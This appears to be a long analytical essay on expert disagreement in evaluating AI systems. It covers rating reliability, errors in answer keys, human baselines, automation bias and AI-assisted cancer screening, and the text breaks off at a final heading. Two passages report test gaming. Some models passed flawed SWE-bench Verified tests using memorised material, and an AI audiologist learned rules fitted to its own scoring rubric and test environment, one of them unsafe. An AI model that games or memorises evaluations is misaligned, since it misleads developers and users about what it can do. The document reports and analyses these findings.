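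Ulery and colleagues point out that no objective standard settles whether a smudged print is good enough to support a conclusion, and that examiners may differ in how they weigh the harm of a false identification against the harm of a missed one. That is partly a difference of values. But what happens to a suspect shouldn't depend on which examiner is on duty, so a laboratory has good reason to set one threshold for all its examiners, even if another laboratory could reasonably choose a different one.

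The same reasoning applies to insurance. Nobody knows the correct premium in advance, and a reader who commented on Gelman's post argues that people should assess risks differently so that they don't all make the same mistake at once. This is a good argument for having several insurers with different views, but a poor defence of one insurer whose underwriters disagree by accident. Customers tend to accept that insurer's quotes when they are too low and buy elsewhere when they are too high, so the errors don't cancel out and the company is left with too many underpriced policies.

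Disagreements about research papers are harder to classify. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior committee members about the disputed papers and received feedback on 99 of the 203. In 48% of the responses, the member called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. In 45%, the member stood by the original decision, and in only 7%, the member thought the other committee was right. Some disputes clearly involved a mistake, because one committee had found a faulty proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. In others, competent reviewers disagreed about how much a contribution was worth.

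Cortes and Lawrence warn against removing such differences altogether. If all reviewers shared a misconception, the conference would reject the same kind of paper every year, but with varied reviewers such papers have a chance. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers score clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately, and that the organisers decide how much each score counts. Reviewers would still disagree about whether a proof is rigorous, but the organisers would decide whether rigour matters more than originality.

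Their warning is reasonable, because more agreement might not produce a better selection. Among papers accepted in 2014, review scores had almost no correlation with later citations (0.05). Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, the correlation was 0.22. Citations are a crude measure of quality, and any correlation is harder to see among accepted papers because their scores are all fairly high. Still, reviewers seem better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones.

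Having experts judge the same case twice can help to tell a difference of principle from inconsistency. A radiologist who recalls a woman in March and clears her in September, with no new information, is being inconsistent rather than following a different school of thought. If two experts disagree and each gives the same answer again, the cause may be their training, their values or a lasting error by one of them. Much of the disagreement among fingerprint examiners isn't principled by this test, because they tended to disagree about prints on which individual examiners also changed their own decisions. NeurIPS reviewers scored each paper only once, as people who rate AI answers often do. The half of the variance that Cortes and Lawrence call subjective could therefore reflect firm convictions, passing moods or both.

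## Experts as the standard for grading AI systems

Developers often evaluate an AI system by comparing it with experts. The experts may write the **answer key**, the set of answers that count as correct. They may rate the system's answers, which is common when a question has no single right answer. Or they may take the same test as the system to provide a **human baseline**, the score people get. Errors and inconsistency cause different problems in each role. A mistake in the key makes right answers count as wrong, erratic ratings hide real differences between systems, and a poorly chosen baseline can make a mediocre system look better than people.

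### Psychiatrists rating chatbot replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. Four AI models had written the replies, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model wrote each one. They rated each reply from 1 to 5 on eight scales, two about potential harm and six about qualities such as correctness and empathy. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing their differences.

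The psychiatrists still agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for a single psychiatrist, pooled over all eight scales, was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variance in ratings came from real differences between the replies. Researchers commonly call anything below 0.40 poor. The ICCs for individual scales ranged from 0.087, for how clearly a reply stated the limits of a chatbot, to 0.295, for active listening.

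The pooled figure probably overstates how well the psychiatrists agreed. Six of the eight scales had a lower ICC than the pooled one, and the average across all eight is 0.21. If all three psychiatrists tend to give high marks on one scale and low marks on another, pooling counts this as agreement, even if they disagree about which replies are good.

However, the ICC can be low even when experts' marks are close together, because it falls when the replies are all about equally good, as it does with essays of nearly equal quality. The psychiatrists' average marks were between 3.6 and 4.2, and their individual marks typically differed from the average of the three by about half a point.

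The experts disagreed more where mistakes could do the most harm. The average deviation was 0.60 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most disputed topics, but replies about hallucinations rank marginally higher in their figures. The gap between suicide and ADHD replies is also small, at 0.14 points, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.26.

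In interviews after the ratings, each psychiatrist described a different approach. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the reply would lead the user to seek help, because a safe but cold reply might make the user close the chat. Psychiatrist C emphasised the user's cultural background and wanted chatbots to be explicit about what they are.

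These approaches differed most on the scale for a chatbot's limits. C gave high marks only to replies that reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional, so 332 of the 360 replies got a 2 from C. A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help, and gave marks 1.7 points higher on average.

No rater marked the same reply twice, but a passing mood can't explain 332 identical marks, so C was probably applying a lasting standard. We can be less sure that the disagreement follows schools of psychiatry, because the study had only one psychiatrist from each school. People who explain their marks afterwards may also describe a tidier philosophy than the one they used.

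Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. Jafari and colleagues report that when A gave a 4 for limits, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies, so a 4 from A made a 2 from C only slightly more likely. They also describe C as strict throughout, partly because C gave the highest marks on the two harm scales, where they say a high mark means more harm. Elsewhere they say 5 is the best mark on every scale. If so, C thought the replies were safer than the other graders did.

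### What more raters can buy

The usual remedy for unreliable ratings is to average several of them. If one rater has an ICC of r, the **Spearman–Brown formula** gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula follows from the fact that averaging k independent ratings divides the unwanted variance by k. For the three psychiatrists it gives

3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.807 / 1.538 = 0.52

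which matches the figure that Jafari and colleagues report. More psychiatrists would help further:

| Number of raters | All scales pooled | Limits of a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 25 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

A reliability of 0.75, which many researchers call excellent, would take nine psychiatrists for the pooled ratings but 32 for the scale about limits.

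The formula treats all disagreement as noise, which is a mistake when raters differ on principle. Suppose half of all psychiatrists think a chatbot must say that it isn't a professional and give a 2 to any reply that doesn't, while the other half give the same reply a 4. The average from a panel of a thousand will be almost exactly 3 every time. That average is reliable, but no psychiatrist thinks the reply deserves a 3. If the developer recruited in a country where 70% of psychiatrists took the strict view, the same reply would average 2.6. Adding psychiatrists to the panel gives a more precise estimate of how opinion is divided, but doesn't help the developer decide which side is right.

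The problem also affects how systems behave, because developers use ratings to train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a system learns to produce answers that people prefer. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaged ratings could teach it a compromise that no clinician would defend. They recommend that experts state their approach in advance and that developers keep ratings from different approaches separate. They also suggest that a system act more cautiously, or refer the case to a person, on topics where experts disagree most. They doubt that longer discussions would help, because the experts might just conform.

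No statistic can settle such a dispute, but a better question could avoid much of it. On the scale for limits, the psychiatrists had to judge both whether a reply says that it comes from an AI and whether every reply ought to say so. They should have little trouble agreeing on the first. The second is a policy decision, which the developer can make openly.

### Physicians grading medical answers

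HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, uses narrower questions. Physicians judge, yes or no, whether a chatbot's reply meets a stated criterion, for instance one about referring an emergency or asking for missing information. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians.

The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because they said yes 77% of the time, they would disagree on about 35% by chance alone. Their kappa is therefore roughly 0.36, close to that of the two NeurIPS committees.

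Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The three psychiatrists, by contrast, differed greatly in strictness. Specific yes-or-no questions may leave less room for personal standards, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

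Differences between criteria accounted for another 15.8% of the variance, which leaves 81.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute this remainder to pattern noise and occasion noise. That overstates the noise, because their model has no term for the quality of each reply. If every physician agrees that one reply meets a criterion and another fails it, the difference between the two replies still counts towards the 81.8%.

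The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the chance that two physicians disagree, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement accounts for about 60% of it. The other 40% comes from differences among replies and criteria that the physicians see the same way.

Some of the disagreement looks avoidable. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user's message was ambiguous or left out something important, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Where medicine has no settled answer, they disagreed on 13.4%, hardly more than on the clear cases. Perhaps they could agree that a reply should admit the uncertainty, even if they would have treated the patient differently from one another.

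Developers might get more consistent ratings by including more information in the questions, but the gain would probably be modest because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the apparent effect of missing information may come from the criteria, since physicians disagreed most, in 30.0% of cases, on criteria about seeking more context.

Borgohain and Mariathas also found that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad replies but disagree on borderline ones. This finding is partly circular, because the measure of a reply's quality was the share of physicians who said yes. In 94% of cases only two physicians graded the reply, so any reply they disagreed on counted as borderline. The relationship between quality and agreement was much weaker in a test that avoided most of this circularity.

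No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement comes from individual physicians being inconsistent with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas make having physicians regrade the same cases their highest priority, and it would be fairly cheap.

Developers also use experts' verdicts to check automated graders, AI models that score other models' answers. When grading answers on HealthBench, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), which tests how chatbots affect their users, the majority of experts agreed with the automated grader in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Matching experts as well as they match each other is an easy standard to meet when the experts often disagree.

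### Scoring clear and disputed cases separately

If two doctors disagree about whether a patient has a disease, a coin toss will always match one of them. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, use this example to argue that disputed cases make weak systems look like experts. They propose grouping test cases by how much the experts agreed and reporting a separate score for each group.

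Elangovan and colleagues assume that each expert has a probability p of choosing the answer that most experts would choose. On 100 questions with p = 0.6, an expert will score about 60 and has roughly a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80 or more. With p = 0.9, that chance is 99%. A low score can therefore come from disputed questions rather than a lack of skill. The researchers recommend separate scores, especially when the overall score is below 80%.

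In a test on 500 chest X-rays, five radiologists judged each image for 12 findings, and their majority verdict served as the answer key. Three other radiologists, who supplied the human baseline, matched the key 95% of the time when the panel of five was unanimous, but only 63% of the time when it split three to two.

The results for one finding, whether the image shows a medical device, illustrate how the gap between people and an AI model can depend on the cases:

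| Panel's verdict | X-rays | Radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split 3 to 2 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| Split 4 to 1 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| Unanimous | 345 | 98% | 72% |
| All | 500 | 93% | 72% |

The radiologists scored 26 percentage points higher than the model on the clear images but only 5 points higher on the most disputed ones. Because most of the images were clear, the model's weakness is still visible in the overall gap of 21 points. If only a fifth of the images had been clear and the rest had been the most disputed kind, with opinion split three to two, the same radiologists would have scored 73% and the same model 64%.

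A more dramatic example in the paper, on detecting enlarged hearts, is less convincing. The radiologists and Gemini 3 had similar overall F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms (0.68 for the radiologists and 0.66 for the model). On the unanimous images, the radiologists scored 0.70 and the model 0.35. But only six of those 162 images showed an enlarged heart, so the F1 scores are very unstable. Pooling all the images hid almost none of the radiologists' lead in plain accuracy, which was 6 points overall and 7 on the unanimous images.

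Elangovan and colleagues also reanalysed about 200,000 German mammograms, but there they scored the human readers against a key made from those same readers' verdicts. Whenever the two readers of a mammogram agreed, the human score was automatically 100%, so the comparison can't show how well a new radiologist would do.

Reporting separate scores is still a good idea, and it takes no extra work once several experts have judged each case. But unanimous experts can be wrong, as with the mammograms that mislead most radiologists, so an answer key based on biopsies or later diagnoses is better where one exists. Five experts are also a small panel. If 90% of all radiologists would give the same verdict on an image, a panel of five would be unanimous only 59% of the time. Developers also shouldn't discard the disputed cases, because those may be the ones where patients most need good judgment.

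### Errors in the answer key

Suppose an expert has written the key for a set of yes-or-no questions and has got a share e of the answers wrong. A system that is truly right with probability a gets a point when both it and the key are right, and also when both are wrong:

score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10% of the answer key is wrong and the errors are independent, a system that is truly 95% accurate scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%. A system that is truly 85% accurate scores 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 78%. The better system stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 10 points to 8. An error rate of e in the key multiplies every gap between systems by 1 − 2e.

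A perfect system would score only 90% on this key. To score higher, a system has to repeat some of the key's mistakes, which might happen if it learned from the same experts or was trained on the key itself. A less accurate system could therefore get the highest score.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. Its answer key is a set of automatic tests that a correct solution should pass. Three software engineers had checked every problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. The company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a new audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one.

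They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions. One test, for example, required a specific function name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for things that weren't in the description. One problem described a single bug, but its tests covered three. The other 5.1% had other faults.

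OpenAI chose problems on which a model had failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. A system that solved everything except those would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. So most of the remaining room for improvement consisted of flawed problems, which a good programmer could fail because of those flaws. The true number of flawed problems may be higher, because the audit left out problems that o3 solved reliably, and some of those may only look solved because their tests accept bad solutions.

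Some models nevertheless passed tests that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems with such tests. In one, its written reasoning referred to a detail from the software's release notes that the tests required but the problem didn't mention. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce parts of the problems or their solutions from memory. The flawed tests therefore gave an advantage to models that had seen the material before.

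OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro. It later found serious faults in about 30% of that set's 731 public problems also, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, had even more errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Together these were 42% of the set, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's announcements. Models' scores rose, but their ranking stayed broadly the same.

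This is the expected result if errors in the answer key affect all systems about equally. Someone who used the old scores to choose the best model would usually have chosen correctly, but the scores understated how much research-level mathematics AI could do. If a third of the answers in a key are wrong and lucky matches are rare, even a perfect system scores only 67%.

Both audits probably missed some mistakes that the answer key and the AI share. An AI-assisted review is most likely to flag a problem when the AI's answer differs from the key, and OpenAI looked only at problems that a model had failed. The corrected scores may therefore be slightly too high. Auditors could estimate how many of these shared mistakes remain by having people recheck a random sample of all the problems.

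### The human baseline

On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, people scored 60% on average. Yet each puzzle had been solved by at least two people, so the human score could also be given as 100%. The two figures are compatible, because if ten people each have a 60% chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least two succeed is 99.8%. An AI system that scores 80% would be well above the average person but well below the group.

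The average human score suits a claim about an AI system replacing one ordinary person, while the group's score shows what people can do when someone who sees the answer can share it. Neither score shows how well the best individual did. The number of tries also matters, because a system that gets many attempts at each puzzle has an advantage similar to a group's.

Evaluators also have to choose how to treat time. A person who needs 20 minutes for a problem will fail it under a 10-minute limit, so a strict limit turns a test of ability into a test of speed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses time as its main measure. It reports how long skilled people take to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. But METR has measured human times for only a few of its longest tasks and estimates the rest.

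Such estimates can be far off, since software developers' forecasts for the same task can change a lot from day to day. If every estimate were double the true time, every system's result would also be doubled, but the rate of progress from one system to the next would look the same. If only the long tasks were overestimated, recent progress would look faster than it was. Measured times also have problems, because a programmer who is new to a project may need much longer than one who maintains it.

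Low motivation and fatigue can also lower the human score. Volunteers with nothing to gain from a benchmark may give up on questions they could have answered, as some students probably do in PISA. In a long session with a fixed question order, fatigue can lower scores on the later questions.

The answer key can limit the human baseline that an AI system is compared with. In the chest X-ray study, the radiologists' score depended on how often they agreed with a panel of five colleagues. On the most disputed images, a radiologist lost a point for being right when most of the panel was wrong.

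Readers can judge a baseline only if they know how the researchers obtained it. Wei and colleagues published a checklist for human baselines in 2025, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) set out a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' knowledge of chemistry and biology. Under this standard, developers should report how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the people's test and the AI system's. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why.

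Developers were not yet meeting this standard when it appeared. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the standard with three companies' reports from that spring. All three reports included several of the recommended details about their tests, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from every report.

### Moderate agreement and a large difference

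Raters can identify a much better system even if they don't agree closely. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) compared an AI system with 17 practising audiologists, who diagnose and treat hearing problems. The system and the audiologists held typed consultations about the same 58 cases, with another AI model playing the patient. Four other audiologists rated the transcripts without knowing who had conducted the consultations. Each consultation had two raters.

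The raters agreed only moderately. The ICC was 0.57 for a single rater and 0.73 for the average of two, an increase the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. But the AI system outscored the audiologists in all 58 cases, averaging 4.30 on a five-point scale compared with their 2.96. When the same rater scored both consultations for a case, the AI system scored higher in 107 of 115 comparisons. All four raters gave it a higher average score, although its lead ranged from 0.64 points with one rater to 2.34 with another.

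The AI system's lead of 1.35 points is so large that the noise hardly matters. The lead varied from case to case with a standard deviation of about 0.73 points, partly because of the raters and partly because of the cases. Over 58 cases, this gives a standard error of about 0.1, and the lead is 14 times as large. A lead of only 0.1 points would be hard to distinguish from chance, and the researchers would need about 420 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Developers comparing two versions of a good chatbot are often looking for small differences, so they need far more ratings than this study had.

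However, agreement on who did better doesn't make the comparison fair. Li and colleagues built the system by having it practise on 73 other cases and scoring it with the same 21-item list that the raters later used. Several of the rules it learned match particular items on the list. Others concern the test environment, such as how to use the limit of 30 turns and how to make the simulated patient release test results, and wouldn't help an audiologist in a clinic. The largest gap was on an item that included written plans for the patient, which a chatbot can produce quickly. Several of the researchers, including the two lead authors, also belong to a company called Orka Labs.

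Because the raters all used the same list, they could all favour the same system and still overlook the same faults. Li and colleagues examined the system's rules and found some that a clinician would have to correct before any real use. One is not to send a patient with a sudden symptom back for urgent care if a specialist has already seen them, even if the symptom is getting worse. For sudden hearing loss, that could mean missing the period in which guidelines recommend further steroid treatment. Yet on whether the consultation referred patients urgently when it should, both raters failed 17 of the human consultations and only one of the AI system's.

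## Experts as the check on AI systems in use

Hospitals and courts that use AI systems often keep an expert as a **fallback** to review the system's output, correct it or take over. The expert has to catch the system's errors without changing its right answers, and can be good at one but bad at the other.

### When a reviewer helps

Suppose an AI system is wrong in 5% of cases, and a reviewer corrects 70% of its errors but wrongly overrides 2% of its correct answers. The review leaves 1.5% of cases wrong (30% of 5%) and adds new errors in 1.9% (2% of 95%), so 3.4% are wrong afterward. A reviewer who corrects only 30% of the errors leaves 3.5% wrong and adds the same 1.9%, for a total of 5.4%, which is higher than the 5% error rate without review.

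In general, if the system is wrong with probability e, and the reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share w of its correct answers, then

errors after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Review reduces the number of errors only if ec is larger than (1 − e)w. In the example, the reviewer has to correct 38% of the errors to break even.

The same reviewer can go from useful to harmful as the system improves:

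| AI system wrong before review | After a reviewer who corrects 70% | After a reviewer who corrects 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8% | 8.8% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 5.4% |
| 2% | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| 1% | 2.3% | 2.7% |

Once the system is wrong in fewer than about 2.8% of cases, even the better reviewer does more harm than good. A hospital that upgrades its software but keeps the old review procedure could therefore lose much of the improvement.

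The sum treats all errors as equally serious, which is often wrong. If the system's errors are missed cancers and the reviewer's are needless follow-up tests, a reviewer who corrects only 30% of the system's errors may still be well worth having.

Some errors also never reach the reviewer. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that an outside check of 38,455 hospital stays found that the software missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors could dismiss the false alarms, but the missed cases produced no alert for them to review. Doctors who saw one alert at a time also couldn't tell how often the software failed overall.

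### Shared blind spots

A reviewer catches fewer of an AI system's errors if both find the same cases difficult. Suppose 200 of 1,000 cases are hard. The system gets 40 of the hard cases and 10 of the easy ones wrong, or 5% overall. A reviewer working alone would get 80 of the hard cases and 20 of the easy ones wrong, or 10% overall. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, the reviewer would catch 90% of the system's 50 errors. But most of those errors are on hard cases, where the reviewer is right only 60% of the time. The reviewer would catch about 24 of the 40 errors on hard cases and nearly all of the 10 on easy ones, or about 68% in total.

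Experts share blind spots. A second fingerprint examiner, for example, missed the same matches as the first more often than chance would predict. Some evidence suggests that experts also share blind spots with AI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial program on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. Interval cancers are those found between screening rounds in women whose screening had found nothing. The newer version gave its highest score to only 44.5% of these, about the same as the older version (45.0%). The upgrade therefore helped only with cancers that radiologists were already finding.

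However, many interval cancers aren't blind spots, because they weren't visible at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 82 cases they found no visible sign of cancer even in hindsight, which leaves 37 possible misses. The Norwegian figures also give some reason for optimism. The program gave its top score to almost half of the interval cancers, so it could draw attention to some that readers overlook.

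### Experts who follow the system's mistakes

The 68% depends on the reviewer judging each case independently. In practice, reviewers usually see the system's answer first, and a wrong answer can mislead them. Researchers call this **automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's advice and disregard evidence against it.

Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the rate fell from 80% to 20%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the 40 in the main test were wrong, a far higher error rate than in real systems. The experiment is good evidence that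 bad advice can sway even experienced radiologists, but it can't show how often this happens in a clinic.

A second study in the same review measured the loss more directly. Ten British readers examined 60 sets of mammograms, with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% without the prompts but only 39% with them. The break-even point in the earlier example was almost exactly 39%, so a person who looks like a good fallback when tested without AI could add almost nothing when working with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

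Telling experts about the problem may not prevent it. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. Those whose advice contained serious errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who got unaltered advice. But all the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

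In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert, so the cause may not be a special trust in machines. If so, an organisation that replaced its AI system with a senior colleague's opinion would have a similar problem. A better remedy would be to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see anyone else's.

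### What radiologists did with AI predictions

Experts can also make poor use of good advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 227 professional radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and in some cases they also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's estimated probability of each condition, or both. For each condition they gave their own probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

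The researchers ran the experiment in three ways. In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients' cases, 15 with each combination of information. In the second, 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 cases with all four combinations, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier readings. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 cases first without the AI's predictions and then with them. The answer key was the average opinion of five chest specialists, so it has the weaknesses of any key based on expert opinion, but the results were similar with several other versions of the key.

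The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. (In the first version of Agarwal and colleagues' paper, which had 180 radiologists, it was more accurate than almost two-thirds of them.) Yet showing its predictions to radiologists did not significantly improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved 18% closer to the predictions. Showing them the clinical history, which the AI never saw, did bring their estimates 4% closer to the answer key.

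The average includes both gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the AI's prediction when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues also report that the AI helped radiologists who had been uncertain and worsened the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. This second pattern is weaker evidence because radiologists' ordinary inconsistency could produce part of it. Even without AI, a radiologist who is confident and right on one reading will sometimes be less sure when reading the same case again, and one who is unsure the first time will sometimes do better.

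### Two mistakes in combining information

To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared them with someone who combines the evidence perfectly. Their model, leaving out a constant, is

log(odds with AI) = b × log(AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds that the patient has the condition. A perfect reasoner gives full weight to both this evidence (b = 1) and their own assessment (d = 1). The estimates for the radiologists were b = 0.26 and d = 0.87, so they gave the AI far too little weight.

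Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of a condition, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's evidence should multiply those odds by 4. The radiologist should then move to even odds, or 50%, but with the estimated weights would move only to about 30%.

Underweighting the AI's prediction should do no harm on its own, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction. The harm comes from the radiologists' other mistake, which was to treat the prediction as separate from what they had already seen, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

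Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance at 60%, while the AI gives 30%. If the AI typically gives 70% when there is a shadow like this one, its 30% is a sign that the shadow is harmless, and the radiologist should lower their estimate. A radiologist who overlooks this raises it instead, because 30% is three times the usual rate. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 21.5% of readings, the AI's prediction taken alone suggested raising the estimate when the radiologist should have lowered it, or the reverse.

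### Dividing the cases instead of sharing them

Because of these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues favour giving most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and only a few to a radiologist who also sees the AI's prediction. The best division depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. For one common finding, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs much more, radiologists should handle about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the prediction. The most accurate division would reduce the harm from errors compared with having a radiologist read everything unaided, and would save about $5 of the $10 that a radiologist's time costs per patient.

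Under this plan, the expert takes over uncertain cases instead of reviewing every answer. That avoids automation bias, but nobody checks the cases the AI decides. The software could fail unnoticed, as the sepsis model did, unless the hospital had another way to detect failures, such as having radiologists read a random sample of those cases.

The plan also depends on how these radiologists used this AI. The program dates from 2019 and looked only at the X-ray, so a newer system that also reads the clinical history might leave radiologists with less to add. The radiologists had seen 50 example predictions before they began, but they got no feedback on when to trust the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if radiologists combined the information correctly, the best plan would send many more cases to a radiologist with AI. They don't know whether training could achieve that. Their working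 paper has not been through journal review.

A trial with written cases had a similar result. According to Sánchez, 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on diagnostic reasoning when they could use the language model GPT-4 and 74% when they could not, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The effect of access to GPT-4 is uncertain (the adjusted difference could be anything from −4 to 8 points), there were only six cases, and GPT-4 is now old. But in both experiments, people with access to a more accurate system did worse than the system alone.

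### AI in cancer screening

Results from real screening programmes are more encouraging. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the completed Swedish MASAI trial. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see the software's findings. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. There were 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the comparison group, according to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

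| Result, as reported by Sánchez | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists found about one more cancer for every 700 women, with 44% fewer readings. Interval cancers are the best test of the fallback because they include the cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. If the single reader had relied too much on low scores, there should have been more interval cancers. There were slightly fewer, and the confidence interval for the ratio (0.65 to 1.18) rules out an increase of more than 18%.

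It is less certain how much the extra detection helps patients. The rates imply about 75 more cancers found at screening in the AI group but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some would have become dangerous later, and the purpose of screening is to find those early. Others might never have caused harm, and treating those would only hurt the patient. The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% doesn't show how much patients benefit, because finding a harmless cancer at screening raises that figure too.

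*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the benefit is probably genuine, since most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Invasive cancers are more likely to cause harm than those still confined to the milk ducts, but some small ones that haven't spread could grow too slowly to do so. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. The next screening rounds should provide better evidence, because if the software led to earlier detection, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group later.

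MASAI is compatible with the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. MASAI compared two whole ways of organising screening, so the benefit may have come from sending the second reader to the riskiest images rather than from better decisions by individual radiologists. Sánchez suggests another reason, that radiologists can quickly check a marked spot on an image, whereas checking a diagnosis takes almost as much work as making one. Results from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, fit this explanation. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when software marked suspicious growths and in 40.4% without it. Nobody has directly tested Sánchez's explanation.

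Another arrangement keeps the judgments of people and software apart. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Used this way, the AI checks the experts and can't weaken their first reading. But it saves the radiologists no time, and saving time is the main attraction of AI for programmes that are short of readers.

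### Whether doctors lose their skill

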